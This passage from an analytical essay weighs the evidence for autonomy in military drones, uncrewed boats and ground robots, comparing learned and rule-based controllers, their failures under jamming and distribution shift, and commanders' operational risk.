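Later reports of success also omit important numbers. The American shipbuilder HII tested two Romulus-25 boats at sea and delivered them in December 2025. According to a DIU memorandum quoted in MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test*, the design can cross hundreds of miles of contested water autonomously, wait in an assigned area and sprint to intercept an uncooperative, manoeuvring vessel. The tests included government-led assessments of the autonomy and trials in degraded conditions.

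A customer's endorsement is better evidence than a company's own claim, and intercepting a vessel that is trying to get away is much harder than following a route. But the announcement omits how many interceptions the boats attempted, how many succeeded and how often a person took over. It also does not define "degraded", so it is unclear whether that included spoofing.

Lattice has also had successes. In July 2026, Anduril said in an announcement in Seapower (2026) that at an exercise called Lanternfish, the software had taken in tracks from another company's underwater sensor system and passed the resulting picture to the Navy's command system, without either side having to write custom software. This is a relevant improvement because communication between different companies' systems had been a weak point in 2025. But combining sensor tracks is a different task from steering 30 boats,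 so the exercise provides little evidence that Lattice can steer them well.

The South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and Anduril have reported their first demonstration of autonomous navigation as a breakthrough, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. That claim deserves little weight until someone other than the makers has described the course, the traffic and the human interventions.

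The Navy has meanwhile kept buying drone ships, and ordered 30 in September 2026. *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* (Trevithick, 2026) calls the order an important step in an area where the service has persistently struggled. The order shows that the Navy wants the ships and is willing to accept some risk to get them, but it isn't evidence of how well they perform.

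### Why Ukraine's boats are a different case

Uncrewed boats have won battles. In February 2024, Ukrainian operators steering Magura V5 boats by video sank the Russian missile corvette *Ivanovets* and the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* in the Black Sea. Reuters reported that Ukraine's sea drones, which cost close to $250,000 each, had effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet but were still primarily remote-controlled in 2025.

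These attacks are strong evidence that small uncrewed boats can sink warships, but only weak evidence that a boat can choose its own route or target, because a person chose both. *The first USV duel* (Cazalet, 2026) describes a fight between Ukrainian and Russian drone boats as the beginning of robotic warfare at sea. It may well be, but the fight doesn't show that either boat was autonomous, because two remotely controlled boats could have fought it.

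The US Navy wants swarms of boats that can move without human command, partly to hinder a possible Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. Remote control would be difficult there, since every boat would need an operator and a link that survived jamming. The American boats may cost as much as a few million dollars each. At $2.5 million, one would cost as much as ten of Ukraine's, so the Navy could afford to lose fewer of them while relying more on their software. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and couldn't do.

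### Uran-9 in Syria

The best-documented early failure on land also involved remote control. Russia tested the Uran-9, a tracked robot armed with a 30-millimetre cannon and missiles, in Syria in the late 2010s. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, gave an unusually frank account of the results at a Russian military conference in 2018.

Operators could control the robot from only about 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings, although they had expected several kilometres. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Parts of the suspension broke, the cannon fired late on six occasions and failed completely once, and the robot could not aim accurately on the move. Its sights could find targets no more than about two kilometres away. Anisimov did not expect robots of this kind to be ready for ordinary combat for another 10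 to 15 years. The manufacturer later said it had dealt with the problems found in Syria, and Russia took the robot into service.

Uran-9's failures were mostly in its radio and machinery, though people often cite it as a failure of autonomous weapons. Mechanical faults such as a broken spring are not evidence about written rules. The lost radio links do show why armies want more autonomy, since a robot that may be out of contact for 90 minutes needs a way to get itself out of danger. But adding that autonomy to a machine with poor sights would be dangerous. Anisimov's frankness makes his account more credible than sales material, but his figures don't include the total number of missions, so the failure rate is still unknown.

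### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has since used ground robots much more widely. They carry ammunition and food forward, bring back wounded soldiers and lay mines in places where drones would quickly find a truck. Some carry machine guns. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and aerial drones. In July 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. Its parent corps later reported that one robot with a machine gun had helped hold a position for 45 days.

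Operators controlled these robots remotely. The robots spared soldiers some very dangerous work, which is an achievement whether or not the software made any decisions. But the claims came from the units involved, which have good reasons to publicise their successes. A 45-day record would mean more if we knew how many attacks the robot faced, how often it went back for repairs, and how many similar robots the enemy destroyed in the first week.

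DARPA's RACER vehicles, by contrast, drove themselves over rough country and took part in realistic exercises, but nobody was trying to destroy them. Together, the two records do not show that self-driving robots work in battle, because the strongest combat record on land belongs to robots with little autonomy, and the strongest evidence for autonomy comes from settings without a real enemy.

Remote control can also hide the cases that matter most for autonomy. An operator might drive a supply robot around a crater, stop for a wounded soldier and take a different route because an enemy drone is overhead. The delivery counts as a success, but a robot driving itself would have had to make all three decisions. To learn whether it could, a unit would need to record what the robot's software would have done and compare that with the operator's choices.

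### Altius and Ghost

In November 2025 a US military aircraft released an Altius, a winged surveillance and attack drone made by Anduril, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone fell 8,000 feet (about 2.4 kilometres) nose-first into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in another test soon afterwards. Reuters took these details from an Air Force test summary for its article *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, so the crashes themselves are hard to dispute.

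The cause of the two crashes is much less clear. According to Chomsky, Anduril's published reply describes a software problem that made an Altius launch tube recoil in a way that raised safety concerns. The company paused that demonstration, fixed the problem and flew the drone two days later. The recoil does not by itself explain the crashes, which might equally have come from a jammed control surface or a wing that failed to open. Without a known cause, they shouldn't be counted as failures of rule-coded software.

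Anduril also said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours and that the failures were isolated. Anduril did not provide the results of those flights, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. If those two crashes were the only ones in 2,000 hours, the rate would be one per 1,000 hours, which is tolerable for a drone that an army may use only once, but 20 more would raise it to one per 91 hours. On the day of the Eglin demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million.

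Ghost, Anduril's small reconnaissance helicopter, provides better evidence of brittleness. Anduril sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the full-scale war. Four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and one of them said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. This looks like brittleness, since a flight plan that depends on satellite positions can work perfectly in a test area but become useless near the front.

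Anduril replied that everyone was having trouble with jamming at the time, which is true, but the first Ghost was still brittle. The company redesigned it using feedback from Ukraine and delivered the new model, Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. According to Anduril, Ghost X met new performance standards in Ukraine and in American electronic-warfare tests. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on Anduril's equipment, citing secrecy laws, so there is little independent evidence of how much the redesign helped.

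A Ghost X also spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which would make the crash an ordinary mechanical failure, and said it had fixed the problem. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance in cold, hot and high-altitude conditions but said units wanted better power management in extreme cold.

Anduril reasonably complains that journalists have picked a few bad incidents out of thousands of tests a year, but the company's own numbers need the same scrutiny. It says one brigade flew Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties and performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it. The sortie count is useful, but the 300 per cent means little without a definition of effectiveness, and a brigade chosen to try new drones may also have had better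 training or other new equipment. Britain's defence ministry said that Ukraine's navy was satisfied with the Altius drones it had recently received. That is encouraging, but it comes from the government that arranged the contract, and satisfaction doesn't measure how often the drones hit their targets.

### The last few hundred metres

The most successful use of autonomy in Ukraine may be *terminal guidance*, in which software steers an attack drone during its final approach. Jamming is often strongest near the target, and a drone can also lose its radio link as it descends behind trees or hills. The pilot flies toward the target by video and marks it on the screen. The software follows that part of the picture and steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails.

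This works well partly because a person has already found the target and judged it hostile, which leaves few decisions to the software. The software can still lose a vehicle behind smoke or start following a similar shape beside it, but it only has to track the target for a few seconds.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of attack drones from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Anduril gives a similar starting figure of 10–15 per cent for many drones early in the war. If Bondar's estimate is right, a unit that once needed five to ten drones for each hit would now need one or two.

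The improvement depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on to a target, and 30 hit. The success rate is 75 per cent among drones that locked on and 30 per cent among all those launched. The choice also matters for ordinary piloted drones. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served with a drone team in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that his team hit its intended target on 43 per cent of sorties. When he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, technical problems or interference, the figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent.

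His team's 43 per cent was also well above Bondar's starting point of 15 per cent, so terminal guidance would have had less to add. Reaching 75 per cent would be an increase of about three-quarters for his team, compared with a fivefold increase from Bondar's starting point. Either gain would be worth having, because the extra computing costs little compared with a wasted drone. But a fair test would give the same crews both types of drone, against similar targets under similar jamming, and count every launch.

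Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that Russia was using the V2U attack drone around Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine, and that the drone could search for and select targets autonomously. It carried a single satellite-navigation module and a small computer with an Nvidia processor. The agency thought the drone could also navigate without satellite signals by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground.

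The wreckage shows that the V2U's hardware is powerful enough to run image-recognition software, but not how often that software finds a real target or mistakes a civilian car for a military one. The agency's report gave no hit rate, and a country at war may have reasons to emphasise how dangerous its enemy's weapons are. Even Russia may not know the error rate, because if a V2U has no link to its operator when it attacks, the only record of what it chose and what else was in view may be destroyed with the drone.

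## Do learned systems remove the brittleness?

Learned systems remove some of the brittleness of written rules, most clearly when a drone flies fast among obstacles. They still fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and the cause is usually harder to find than with written rules. The kind of image-recognition software that Russia's V2U drone could run is normally a learned system. Developers train it on thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing rules that describe what a tank looks like.

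### How training replaces a rule

Most learned systems are *neural networks*, formulas with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one to fly, developers let it control a simulated drone, score the result, and have a computer adjust each weight slightly in whichever direction improves the score. They repeat this many times and then usually freeze the weights. After that, the same input normally produces the same output, as with a rule.

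The network also responds to inputs that were not in its training data. If it has learned to fly through gaps 1.2 and 1.4 metres wide, it will probably manage one of 1.3 metres, although nobody wrote a rule for that width. It may not respond sensibly to a half-metre gap hung with netting, because nothing in its training determined what it should do there.

People still choose what a learned system is rewarded for. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) combined seven rewards and penalties, including ones for progress, smoothness and collisions, and tuned the balance by trial and error. When they measured progress by straight-line distance to the goal, the drone often got trapped in dead ends and succeeded in 35 per cent of simulated runs at 5 metres a second. When they measured it along the shortest route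 around the obstacles, success rose to 68 per cent. The network and the scenes were the same, so a badly chosen reward can cause failures just as a badly chosen rule can.

### The forest flights of 2021

In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, researchers from the University of Zurich and Intel trained a quadcopter entirely in simulation to fly through real forests. They first wrote a teacher program that had a perfect map of each simulated scene and unlimited computing time. It sampled about 50,000 paths for the next second of flight and kept the best three.

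The student was a neural network that received only the inputs a real drone would have: a noisy depth image, its own speed and tilt, and the desired direction. It learned to predict three of the teacher's paths at a time, because a drone can often pass a tree on either side, and a network that predicts only one path may average left and right and fly into the trunk. The researchers also let the student fly and had the teacher label the situations the student got into, so the training covered the student's own mistakes.

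The training took place in 850 simulated environments containing either trees or simple shapes such as boxes and cylinders. The researchers used depth images because simulated depth images resemble real ones much more closely than simulated colour images do. A version trained on colour images did much worse.

The real drone made 56 flights. Its operators gave it a line to follow that ran through obstacles, so it had to leave the line to avoid them.

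| Setting | Average speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forests and snowy mountainsides (31 flights) | 3 and 5 m/s | No crashes |
| | 7 m/s | 8 of 10 succeeded |
| | 10 m/s | 60 per cent succeeded |
| Ruins, a derailed train and other built settings (19 flights) | 3 to 7 m/s | No crashes |
| Gap about 0.8 m wide in a hangar (6 flights) | 3 and 5 m/s | No crashes |

A commercial Skydio R1 drone failed at the hangar gap three times, stopping twice and hitting the wall once. But the researchers had given their own network extra training for this task, in 100 simulated environments with a gap in a wall, while the Skydio had no such preparation.

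They also compared the network with two conventional planners in simulation. One of these, FastPlanner, built a map before choosing a path and took 65 milliseconds on a desktop processor, while the network took 10. In the simulated forest, all three systems succeeded at 3 metres a second. At 10 metres a second, neither planner completed a run, while the network completed 60 per cent. FastPlanner's developers had demonstrated it only at up to 3 metres a second, so the faster runs were well outside its operating envelope.

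The comparison with sensor noise was more persuasive. When the researchers replaced perfect depth measurements with realistic ones, FastPlanner failed completely at 5 metres a second and above, because it needed two or three observations to confirm an obstacle. The network's performance didn't drop at speeds up to 7 metres a second, and dropped by about 10 per cent at 10. It had learned to allow for noise by training on the same kind, so programmers didn't have to write a filter.

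The network was also limited by the program it learned from. At 10 metres a second, that program often found no safe path for the network to copy, even with a perfect map.

### Faster drones in 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*, trained a drone's neural network without a teacher. Their simulator calculated how a small change to each of the network's weights would have altered a whole flight, so the computer could improve the network directly. The drone reached 20 metres a second in a forest, twice the earlier speed, with an onboard computer that cost $21.

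The same team placed three drones on each side of a gate too narrow for all of them to pass at once and had the groups swap sides. According to the paper's earlier version, *Back to Newton's Laws* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the drones waited, followed one another and backed away to let others through, without communicating or being given a right-of-way rule. This is good evidence that learning can produce useful responses that programmers did not specify, though a motion-capture system supplied each drone's velocity and the direction of its goal.

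In April 2025 a learned controller beat three human world champions in a drone-racing tournament in Abu Dhabi, flying at up to 100 kilometres an hour. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone used one ordinary camera and motion sensors, with no outside positioning. But the drone knew the track and where its 11 gates were. It came third in a separate race among four autonomous drones, which *MonoRace* attributes to the drone's lack of any collision avoidance.

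Other drones with learned systems have done well in clutter. *Neural-Primitive* (2026) reports a peak speed of 6.1 metres a second in a forest with one tree per six square metres. The drone in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) had a limit of 10 metres a second but flew at about 5 in open parts of a forest and 3 in the densest. In *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2026), an event-camera drone reached 9.8 metres a second indoors and succeeded in all five environments, again with external positioning.

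Drones can reach these speeds without a learned planner. In *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that SUPER, the Hong Kong lidar drone, also exceeded 20 metres a second with a conventional planner. Each time it plans, it computes a fast path that may cross unknown space and a safe one that stays in space its lidar has found to be free. In *LOONG*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that another lidar drone reached 18 metres a second and completed ten trials in a row. Its planner is mostly conventional, with a small network to estimate how long each part of the path should take. Guan and colleagues say the useful range of visual perception is typically less than 5 metres, so lidar probably accounts for much of the difference between these two planners and older ones.

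### When the scenery changes

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a learned system was trained on and the conditions it operates in. It occurs when a drone trained among trees flies into a street, and it also occurred when traffic cones confused the TravSUITE vehicle.

Researchers often measure this shift by accident, when they test another team's controller in their own scenes. The 2021 controller completed eight of ten runs at 10 metres a second in its developers' simulated city. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested it in a different simulated city and reported very low success rates. Their own controller succeeded in 90 per cent of their test runs, but it did worse when Zhang, Lei and colleagues ran it in 16 scenes of their own. The table gives the percentage of 160 simulated runs that each controller completed at each target speed.

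| Controller | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO-Planner (conventional) | 71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NavRL (learned) | 43 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues (learned) | 71 | 56 | 58 | 51 |
| Zhang, Lei and colleagues (learned, with a safety filter) | 97 | 96 | 74 | 57 |

Rival teams may set up each other's software badly, and they have little incentive to find its best settings. The comparison is also uneven because the controller from Zhang, Hu and colleagues flew at only about 3 metres a second whatever its target speed. Even so, success rates clearly depend on the test scenes as much as on the controller. The winning teams designed their own test scenes, though they kept those scenes out of training, and their success rates might also fall in a rival's test.

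Conventional planning does not do well in the table either. EGO-Planner fell from 71 per cent to 1 per cent when the speed rose by 2 metres a second, as abrupt a failure as any in the table. Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute this to the time the planner needs to map and replan.

### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator differs from the real world in ways its programmers may not notice. For example, engineers can often ignore air resistance for slow drones. The supplement to *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* reports that above 9 metres a second, drag slowed the team's drone by more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of a falling object. A controller trained without drag would misjudge its speed badly.

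The team recorded a minute of outdoor flight, replayed the commands in the simulator, and chose the drag values that brought the simulated speed closest to the GPS speed. They then trained the network on a range of values around these. Bahnam and colleagues varied their simulated drone much more, changing most of its physical properties by 40 per cent or more in training. The real drone still finished the fastest lap, though it sometimes differed from the standard model by more than 30 per cent.

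Their simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well. Each network succeeded in about 90 per cent of simulated runs, but some real crashes came from errors in the drone's visual estimate of its own position, which the simulator did not model accurately. The networks had trained with inaccurate motor and drag values, but without realistic errors in the position estimate. Varying the simulation protects a drone only against differences that someone thought to vary, so McCarthy's qualification problem still applies.

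Other measurements show that the gap between simulation and reality is uneven. In *ASTER* (2026), a drone carrying a hanging load took 0.98 seconds to fly one loop in simulation and 1.34 in reality, 37 per cent longer. For two loops, the difference was only 9 per cent. In *ClearNav* (2026), a baseline controller succeeded in 90.3 per cent of simulated runs but flew too wide in a real room and hit the surrounding nets. *ClearNav*'s own controller, which succeeded in 97.1 per cent of simulated runs, did succeed in that room. The difference of about seven percentage points in simulation gave little indication that only one of them would work in the room.

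### How an opponent can fool a classifier

An opponent can create a distribution shift on purpose. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can mislead a *classifier*, a learned system that sorts inputs into categories such as tank, lorry and car.

A simplified classifier shows why. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by either +1 or −1, adds the results, and reports a tank if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the total for one picture is 5,000 above the threshold. If random noise changes every pixel by one unit, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 100, so the label stays the same. An opponent who knows the signs can lower every +1 pixel and raise every −1 pixel by one unit. The total then falls by 10,000 and the classifier no longer reports a tank, although a person would see no difference in the picture.

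Real networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness. The opponent doesn't always need the network's weights, because a pattern that fools one network often fools another trained on similar pictures. Capturing a drone makes such a pattern easier to find. In the field, distance, angle and light weaken these patterns, so one that works on a stored image may fail on a moving vehicle.

Simple tricks can also fool learned detectors. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent several days training a detector on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight. Its developers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data, much as programmers add an exception to a rule, but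 the Marines would then have tried something else.

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has fooled it. If its only categories are tank, lorry and car, it must usually divide 100 per cent among them even when the image shows a tractor. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which two attack drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle under jamming. One identifies it as an enemy tank and the other, with high certainty, as a friendly personnel carrier. Comparing the two confidence scores would not show which drone was right.

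### Robots that draw on general knowledge

Training a drone to avoid trees doesn't teach it what a wounded person is. *Robot foundation models* are an attempt to supply that kind of knowledge. Developers start with a large model trained on pictures and text, often from the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots. The resulting model can turn a camera image and an instruction in ordinary language into movements.

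Learned systems have handled unfamiliar conditions far better than robots controlled by hand-written rules ever did. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 could pick out a toy dinosaur when asked for the extinct animal, and it succeeded in 62 per cent of tests in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

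Early models reacted slowly. The largest version of RT-2 chose an action one to three times a second, so a drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel about 3 to 10 metres between actions. Later designs let a large model set the goal while a smaller, faster network controls the movement. Some models ran partly on remote computers, which would be useless if the link were jammed, but in 2025 Google DeepMind released a version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot itself.

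Results from 2023 to 2025 set only a minimum for what these models could do by late 2026, and they come from homes and laboratories. A model that tidies an unfamiliar kitchen might well recognise a casualty by a road, which would be a large improvement on a height threshold. But its kitchen score does not measure how often it would do so through smoke or when somebody is trying to fool it. Examination and programming scores are even less informative, because those tests involve no sensors or motors.

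### The dispute over rules and learning

Husain and Porter argued that learning is the way to handle cases no programmer could list. Cummings, who classes obstacle avoidance as rule-based, describes algorithms that learn from data as brittle too. Some engineers who use learning partly agree. Guan and colleagues say that racing controllers trained by trial and error often cope poorly with unseen scenarios, and Zhang, Lei and colleagues say that purely learned controllers usually lack a safety guarantee.

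Both sides have good evidence, but much of it concerns different kinds of novelty. Learned controllers cope well with an unfamiliar arrangement of trees, a noisy sensor or a weaker motor, because these are variations on their training conditions. They do much worse with a new kind of object or a deliberate trick. Which side a commander should believe therefore depends on the kind of novelty the mission will involve. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. A drone's record among trees is little evidence of how well a classifier will select targets, nor are the classifier's weaknesses much evidence of how the drone will fly.

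Learned systems can cover more situations than rules, which cover only the conditions someone wrote down. The six drones at the gate worked out a way to take turns, and the 2021 drone flew through ruins after practising among boxes and cylinders. But although engineers can read a list of rules and find what is missing, they can't see a gap in a network until a test happens to reach it.

Rules are easier to explain than learned networks. Engineers can replay a crash with either a rule-coded drone or a frozen network, but the reason for the network's choice is spread across its weights. The Abu Dhabi racer's network is tiny by current standards, with three layers of 64 neurons, but has 8,192 connections between those layers alone. The 2021 design is a little easier to examine because it outputs three possible paths and a predicted collision risk for each.

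The comparison is less one-sided for *repair*. A programmer can change one rule in a minute, though the change can break something else, as the quadcopter's lost-link rule showed. Retraining changes many weights at once, so engineers have to recheck cases that used to work. But learned systems can now adapt quickly to physical changes. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) describes a drone that adapts to unknown disturbances within five seconds, with 81 per cent less error than a conventional adaptive controller. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that practised on its own hardware and raised its peak speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second in about 100 seconds of flight.

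This works because the drone can compare its predicted movement with its actual movement. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank gets no such correction, because it detects an explosion either way and somebody else has to find out what it hit.

*Outside the operating envelope*, neither approach is reliably safer. The racer finished its lap even though its motors behaved differently from the model, and the 2021 drone's performance declined gradually as its speed rose, while EGO-Planner's collapsed. But a rule-coded system can output "unrecognized response", as MYCIN sometimes did, if its programmers included a check. A neural network without such a check produces an answer to any input. Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but its threshold has to trade false alarms against misses.

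### Learned controllers inside written limits

A common compromise is to let a network choose the action and override that choice with a written limit when it looks dangerous. Zhang, Lei and colleagues did this with a *control barrier function*, a formula that requires the drone to act before it gets too close to an obstacle.

Let *r* be the distance to the nearest obstacle, *v* the drone's speed toward it and *s* the safety radius. For a drone heading straight at a stationary obstacle, the condition requires it to brake at a rate of at least

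*α*₁*v* − *v*²/*r* − *α*₀(*r*² − *s*²)/(2*r*)

Engineers tune *α*₁ and *α*₀ to set how early the filter intervenes. Suppose both are 4 and *s* is 1 metre. At a distance of 5 metres and a speed of 2 metres a second, the required braking is negative, so the drone needn't brake. At the same distance and 4 metres a second, it must brake at 3.2 metres per second squared or more. The filter would then raise a network command of 1 to 3.2 but leave a command of 5 unchanged.

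The filter runs in less than half a millisecond. In a set of simulated scenes, it raised the success rate at 7 metres a second from 52 to 75 per cent, changing the network's command in about 13 per cent of control steps. In real indoor flights at that speed, the complete system succeeded in eight of ten trials on the hardest course and in nine or more on the others.

But the filter is a written rule whose condition is a sensor reading. It takes *r* from the same depth camera that feeds the network, so neither can detect a wire that the camera misses, and smoke that looks solid will turn the drone away. With dense moving obstacles, the drone succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated runs, and most failures involved obstacles that approached from outside the camera's view.

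Tuning the filter also involves a familiar trade-off, since large values of *α*₁ and *α*₀ made the drone too cautious and small ones had too little effect. The complete system succeeded in 89 per cent of runs at 3 metres a second, compared with all of them at 5. Zhang, Lei and colleagues think this was partly because the filter's corrections were large compared with the small commands used in slow flight and could cancel the drone's forward movement. The drone then stayed near the obstacles without hitting them, much as the quadcopter did beside the smoke.

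Guan and colleagues warn that barrier constraints may contradict one another or require more than the motors can deliver. If a drone is too close to walls on both sides, no command satisfies both constraints, so someone has to decide in advance which one to relax.

Engineers can instead build the limit into the training. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports that a drone trained under safety constraints reached all 12 of its goals on a cluttered real course but intruded on an obstacle by up to 8 centimetres. The paper suggests treating obstacles as slightly larger during training. This is a sensible fix when the size of the error is known, but it also makes the drone treat every gap as narrower than it is.

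A margin of this kind would not have freed the quadcopter at the crossroads, because a hard limit around the forbidden zone would have turned back a learned controller at the same imaginary edge.

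## What kinds of unpredictability follow for commanders?

A rule-coded machine that always gives the same output for the same input can still surprise its user, because nobody knows which inputs it will receive in combat. Cummings (2026) says the vast majority of the AI in weapons is still rules-based, so commanders can rarely blame surprises on randomness in the software.

Suppose a quadcopter flying through a wood passes each tree on whichever side has more room. At one tree the two sides differ by 3 centimetres, but the drone's laser is accurate only to about 5 centimetres. The measurement error may determine which way the drone goes, and nobody can predict that error. Twenty such trees allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different routes. The commander needs to know the route before take-off, and a replay could explain the turns only after the flight.

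*Predictability*, an essay on real-time computing, criticizes engineers in that field for treating "deterministic" and "predictable" as synonyms. It describes predictability as a matter of degree, with determinism at the far end, where everything about an action is known in advance. The quadcopter's rules are deterministic, but its route is far from fully predictable.

How predictable a machine is also depends on what the commander wants to know. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concentrates on anticipating results such as performance and safety. The quadcopter's route through the wood may be impossible to forecast even if the quadcopter nearly always comes out within two minutes. The supply robot picked its road at random, so no one could predict its trip on a given day, but its average trip was reliably 12 minutes.

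Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how well one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their "predictability problem" covers correct outcomes as well as errors. They argue that even a system with no design mistakes can produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that nobody could have foreseen when it was deployed. One example is the quadcopter that lands in a river because its battery is low.

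### Four things a commander may not know

A system's surroundings are the most familiar source of uncertainty. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. The line was well known, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software. Holland Michel (2021), in the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report *Known Unknowns*, uses the title phrase for failures of this sort. He argues that autonomous systems will certainly have failures that nobody can anticipate, partly because the data they encounter in use differs from the data in development and testing.

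In UNIDIR's announcement of that report, Holland Michel says autonomous systems are unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" goes too far, since nuclear plants have also had unforeseeable failures. But a commander can withdraw a jammed gun more easily than a weapon that is out of contact.

A commander may also not know what errors the machine's software contains. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. At the lower rates, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most might never matter. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines and required enormous work by teams of engineers.

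Learned systems are even harder to inspect. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that the danger depends on what the system controls. A soldier can ignore a strange answer from an opaque object detector that only gives advice, but the same answer can become an attack if the detector is part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets. Generative models add another problem, which GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a summary of Cummings's paper, calls "uncontrolled non-determinism".

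Even simple machines can surprise their owners when they interact. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed line at sea, and each side's software always keeps one more boat there than the other side has. This rule settles after one move against an opponent with a fixed number of boats, but never settles against a copy of itself. If one boat strays up to the line and each response takes five seconds, a minute later one side will have ordered 13 boats there and the other 12. Anyone who had both programs could foresee this, but neither country is likely to show its program to the other.

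The opponent's response is harder to predict from past trials because it can depend on how well the machine has done. Getting through deep mud 100 times is good evidence about how a robot will handle the next muddy road, but getting past an enemy position 100 times also gives the enemy 100 chances to study the robot. More trials may therefore make an old success rate against people less useful.

### Scharre on operational risk

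Scharre argues that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but that their users can't be sure where those conditions end. He therefore rejects the common claim that such systems are simply unpredictable. He divides control into the ability to predict what a machine will do and the ability to correct it when the prediction is wrong. The harm from a fault therefore depends heavily on how much the machine can do before somebody corrects it, which he calls its *damage potential*.

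To show this, he compares four weapons that attack radars. All four could use the same seeker and share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Person approves each target? | Possible wrong attacks before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM homing missile | About 4.5 minutes | Yes, before launch | One, near the intended radar |
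| Harpy loitering weapon | More than 2.5 hours | No | One, anywhere in a wide area |
| Hypothetical drone with human approval | Hours | Yes | Usually one, before the controller stops the rest |
| Hypothetical fully autonomous drone | 8 to 24 hours | No | As many as it has missiles |

Better reliability may not make up for the extra damage a fully autonomous drone can do. Suppose the drone with human approval attacks a wrong target on 2 per cent of missions, and its controller stops it after one shot. A fully autonomous version goes wrong on only 0.5 per cent of missions, but fires all six of its missiles at wrong targets when it does. It goes wrong a quarter as often, yet averages 0.03 wrong attacks per mission, compared with 0.02 for the drone with human approval.

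The argument depends on the controller noticing the error in time. Scharre accepts that controllers often don't, and says that giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel at motorway speed provides only the illusion of control. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* suggests that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. But a controller who misses the first error may still prevent later ones.

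### Perrow's "normal accidents"

Scharre takes much of his argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts that seem unrelated can affect each other. Tight coupling means one failure leads to the next so quickly that people have little time to step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning they are rare but will happen eventually.

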